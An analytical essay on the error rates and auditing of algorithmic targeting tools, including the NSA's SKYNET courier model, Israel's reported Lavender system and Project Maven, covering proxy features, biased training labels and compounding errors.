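The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides dated 5 June 2012 on how the US National Security Agency (NSA) looked for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The analysts began with seven phones they believed couriers used. They calculated 80 features of each phone's travel and use, on the theory that couriers behave alike even if they never call each other.

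The analysts then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to tell the seven couriers' phones from 100,000 phones chosen at random. They left each of the seven out of training in turn and checked how highly the model scored it. Finally, they scored about 55 million phones. The table gives the NSA's results with the cut-off set so that the model missed half of the known couriers. "Tasked" phones are ones the agency had already selected for surveillance.

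| Training data | False alarms | Tasked phones in the top 100 | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 50% | 0.13 expected | 0.64 expected |
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 1 | 5 |
| Known couriers and phones from earlier reports | 0.008% | 6 | 21 |

A false-alarm rate of only 0.18% would mean about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million phones, as Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out. Even at 0.008%, there would be about 4,400. If 100 couriers were using phones in Pakistan and the model found half of them at this lower rate, only about 1% of the flagged phones would belong to couriers.

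These rates are also very uncertain. Finding three or four of seven couriers could reflect a true success rate anywhere from under 20% to over 80%. The 0.008% is only about eight of the 100,000 random phones. The analysts assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. This is reasonable if couriers are rare, but it means that flagging a real courier in the sample would count as a mistake.

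To get more training examples, they searched old intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Of the top 500 phones, 21 were already tasked for surveillance, and they took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap is far greater than chance would produce, but it shows that the model's results matched earlier suspicions, which may have been wrong. If analysts had put people under surveillance partly because of how they travelled, a model based on travel would find them whether or not they were couriers.

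Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, a journalist at Al Jazeera. The slide also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied "absolutely", according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who covers militants may visit the same cities as their couriers and take similar precautions with phones. Enoch and colleagues would call this evidence insensitive, because Zaidan would probably have travelled in much the same way whether or not he had links to al-Qaeda.

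The slides describe a search for couriers and do not show that anyone used the scores to choose people to kill. According to Popular Science, the agency might since have refined or abandoned the method.

### Lavender: testimony and denial

The evidence about Israel's Lavender bears more directly on targeting but is more disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. The Israeli military (the IDF) rejected their account in a statement to The Guardian and in a longer explanation, IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026.

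| | Officers quoted by +972 Magazine | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant | A "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence |
| What its output means | Up to 37,000 people marked as suspected militants, which officers had to treat almost as an order | Not a list of operatives whom the military may attack |
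| Human check on junior targets | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target was male | Independent examination by an analyst and approval by an intelligence officer |

Besides the testimony, a 2023 lecture is evidence that the Israeli military has scored people in this way. In it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, discussed software for "finding new terrorists". +972 Magazine quotes him as saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He said the unit had used the software in Gaza in 2021, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the software was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology.

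The lecture is hard to reconcile with the military's statement to The Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Perhaps the unit had stopped using the software, or the military distinguishes between ranking people for an analyst's attention and predicting whether they are terrorists. Either way, the lecture supports the claim that Israel had such software, but only the officers' testimony supports the claim that officers approved strikes after 20 seconds.

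The military's denial also leaves room for doubt, because much of it describes what its procedures require, such as analysts examining every target, rather than what analysts did. According to The Jerusalem Post, senior officers themselves debated whether AI recommendations received enough scrutiny.

The officers' accounts aren't fully consistent either. +972 Magazine reports that about two weeks into the war, officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two, while another said it took a few weeks to add everyone Lavender had marked to the tracking systems. The 37,000 figure is the largest number of people that Lavender marked, not the number that Israel attacked. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders can't fully judge the reports unless the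 IDF opens its systems to them.

### One inference, from legal definition to location

Wolf uses Lavender as reported to show where an error can enter, without assuming that the report is true. A man in Gaza might have changed phones several times and belong to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

**Legal definition.** Commanders and their lawyers decide which class of people the military may attack. According to +972 Magazine, the Israeli army decided after 7 October 2023 to treat every operative in Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. Wolf finds no sign that Lavender was used in making that decision. The definition contains no proxy because it refers directly to membership in the military wing.

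**Classification.** A person or a program then has to decide whether this man is a member. Wolf distinguishes between *legally determinative features*, which make a person a lawful target, and *proxy features*, which only correlate with them. The WhatsApp group and the changes of phone are proxies. In his 2021 book on military AI, the commander of Unit 8200 gave both as examples of features that could raise a person's rating.

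A uniform is also a proxy, since soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an army. It works well when armies make sure that all their soldiers, and nobody else, wear it. Changing phones is a much less reliable sign of a combatant, because people in a war zone lose, sell and share them. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give similar examples. Software might treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy even though migrant workers also use them, or rifles as a sign of a fighter even though local men carry them to hunt or celebrate.

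Several weak proxies can add up to strong evidence. In Wolf's made-up example, someone with all ten features on a list has a 90% chance of being a lawful target, while someone with nine has an 80% or 75% chance, depending on which one is missing. The military must choose a cut-off. Requiring all ten would spare more civilians but miss the many fighters who never changed phones or joined a suspect group.

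**Location.** Suppose the software gives the man a high rating. According to +972 Magazine, another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked people and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel has a tool that does this, but not how it works. If the tool follows a phone, it uses the phone's location as a proxy for the man's. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that targets often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or someone else, and that most of Lavender's mistakes arose this way. Checking for a male voice would not catch the mistake when a son or brother has the phone.

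Errors at different stages multiply. Suppose a marked man is a member 90% of the time, his phone is still his 90% of the time, and he is really at home for 90% of the alerts. If these are independent, all three are true for

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

of strikes. A commander who knew only that the classification was 90% accurate would greatly underestimate the risk. Wolf concludes that the duty to verify applies at every stage.

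### Labels drawn from earlier designations

Measuring how often such software is right requires knowing who the fighters really are. Armies usually have only their own earlier judgements to check against, and the software may have been trained on those same judgements.

Human Rights Watch says that the software in the Unit 8200 lecture used *positive-unlabelled learning*. The developers give the model a list of known militants and a much larger population whose status nobody has established, and it looks for people who resemble those on the list. Let *s*(*x*) be the probability that someone with data *x* is on the list, and *c* the share of all fighters who are on it. If the list were a random sample of fighters, then

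Pr(fighter | *x*) = *s*(*x*) / *c*.

But the army does not know *c*, because it does not know how many fighters it has failed to identify. Suppose *s*(*x*) is 4% for a man. His chance of being a fighter is 8% if the list contains half of all fighters, but 80% if it contains a twentieth of them.

The list is also unlikely to be a random sample of militants. One officer told +972 Magazine that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives, the people Lavender was supposed to find. Known militants may differ from unknown ones in rank, or in the habits that got them noticed, so a model trained on them may learn what attracts an intelligence agency's attention.

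Sometimes the labels are too broad. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. A model trained on their communications would tend to flag other civilians who do similar jobs. Other sources said Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people with the same name as an operative.

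This also makes the best-known figure about Lavender hard to interpret. According to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it 90% accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas". If that figure held for all 37,000 people selected, about 3,700 had no such affiliation. They would be only about 0.16% of Gaza's unaffiliated residents.

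Sampling error is a minor problem here, since a sample of 300 would give a margin of error of about three and a half percentage points. A larger problem is that Hamas also governed Gaza, so a clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without fighting for it. If the checkers counted 90 of every 100 marked people as correct, and 15 of those 90 were civilian employees, only 75 would be fighters.

The figure also applies only to the cut-off Lavender used at the time. One officer said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. Suppose 90% of the first 10,000 people marked are fighters, and a lower cut-off adds another 10,000, half of them civilians. Overall accuracy then falls to 70%.

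Labels assigned after a strike can also hide mistakes. Boing Boing (2015) describes leaked figures for a five-month period in north-eastern Afghanistan, when American strikes killed 19 intended targets and at least 136 other people. The military classified all the others as enemies killed in action. Some may well have been fighters, since a person can be a lawful target without being the intended one. But the documents recorded a 70% success rate, calculated as intended targets killed divided by the number of operations, which would be the same if all the others had been civilians.

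Suppose strikes kill 60 fighters and 40 civilian men, and the army counts every man as a fighter unless evidence clears him. If it clears only five of the 40, the recorded error rate is 5% instead of 40%. A new model trained on those records would learn to classify the other 35 as fighters.

### Whether the tools reduce harm

The military mainly argues that analysts make better decisions when they can find all the relevant information. In a statement to The Washington Post that the NZ Herald also published, the IDF said its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. That claim is plausible for a tool that alerts an analyst to a report contradicting the case against someone, but less so for one that mainly speeds up approvals.

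Human judgement is also a poor standard in some respects. An officer who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should make more false identifications than people do. A commander can raise the software's explicit cut-off, while officers may not be able to say how much evidence they require.

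A lower error rate can still mean more mistakes if the number of targets grows. Suppose officers identify 50 people by hand and are wrong about 20% of them. They make ten mistakes, while software that identifies 30,000 people and is wrong about 10% makes 3,000. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's target lists in earlier wars held only a few dozen senior operatives. RUSI concludes that Israel used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

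Similar data could help an army avoid civilians, if it is reliable. Human Rights Watch describes a separate Israeli system that tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many people had left each of 620 areas of Gaza. The system used the loss of a phone's signal as a proxy for a civilian's departure. But the electricity was cut off and phone networks were badly damaged, so an area could look empty when its residents were still there and could not charge their phones or connect.

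*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, examines Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect people and vehicles in drone footage and other data. American forces brought Maven to a base in Somalia in December 2017. If Maven made strikes more accurate, civilian harm should have fallen, other things being equal. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

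That counts against confident claims that AI makes war safer for civilians, but it does not show that Maven caused the increase. The rules for approving strikes or the fighting may have changed over the same period. The number of American strikes Maven aided is still classified, so outsiders can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. They also have to decide which of the dead were civilians, which is often disputed.

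Shabibi also describes a 2019 case from Syria. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from work, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show whether the people inside were combatants.

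The strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war on Iran concerned a building, so it does not test inferences about persons.

### What an audit could examine

An auditor with access to a targeting system could start with the list of people it learned from. For each label, the auditor would want to know who assigned it, what evidence they had and whether it meant "fighter" or "affiliated". If the list contained many police officers and civil defence workers, that would be a fault whatever the system's measured accuracy.

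The auditor could also run the system on people whose civilian status is well established, such as doctors, journalists and aid workers. The sample would need to be large, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.16%, 1,000 civilians would produce only one or two false alarms. A sample of 50,000 would produce about 80, enough for some comparison between occupations. Collecting accurate records on so many people could increase surveillance of the local population, which Bruun and Bo warn may be required to get more representative data.

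The auditor could easily run a paired-input test by copying a person's record, removing the WhatsApp group or the changes of phone, and checking whether the rating drops below the cut-off. If the model is a neural network, activation editing might also show which internal features raised the rating. As with fraud detection, neither test can establish whether the person is a fighter.

The human check may be the easiest part to audit. An auditor could slip records of known civilians into the list of proposed targets and count how many the analysts reject. Suppose 10 of every 100 people the software proposes are civilians, and analysts reject half of those civilians but no fighters. About 5% of the approved targets would still be civilians. If analysts checked only that targets were male, they would catch none of the civilian men.

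Computer logs would record how long each approval took. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 people marked by Lavender in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Spending an hour on each person would take 100 analysts about 46 such days. That would be possible, but the army could argue that such a delay was not feasible during a war.

Governments rarely allow outsiders to see any of this. According to SPYSCAPE, Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker who sued over an alleged American attempt to kill him, lost his case after the government argued that disclosing the relevant information would reveal state secrets. An inspector with security clearance could see that information, but would still lack an independent record of who was a fighter. Nobody can question the people killed, and nobody investigates most of the people the software doesn't flag, so the rate at which it misses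 fighters is also unknown. Captured membership lists might help after a war, although an armed group's payroll may also include people who never fought.

An auditor could still detect a breach of the duty to verify without knowing anyone's true status. If the logs show that officers had time to examine the intelligence behind a rating but checked only whether the target was a man, the officers did not do everything feasible to verify his status, even if he turned out to be a fighter.
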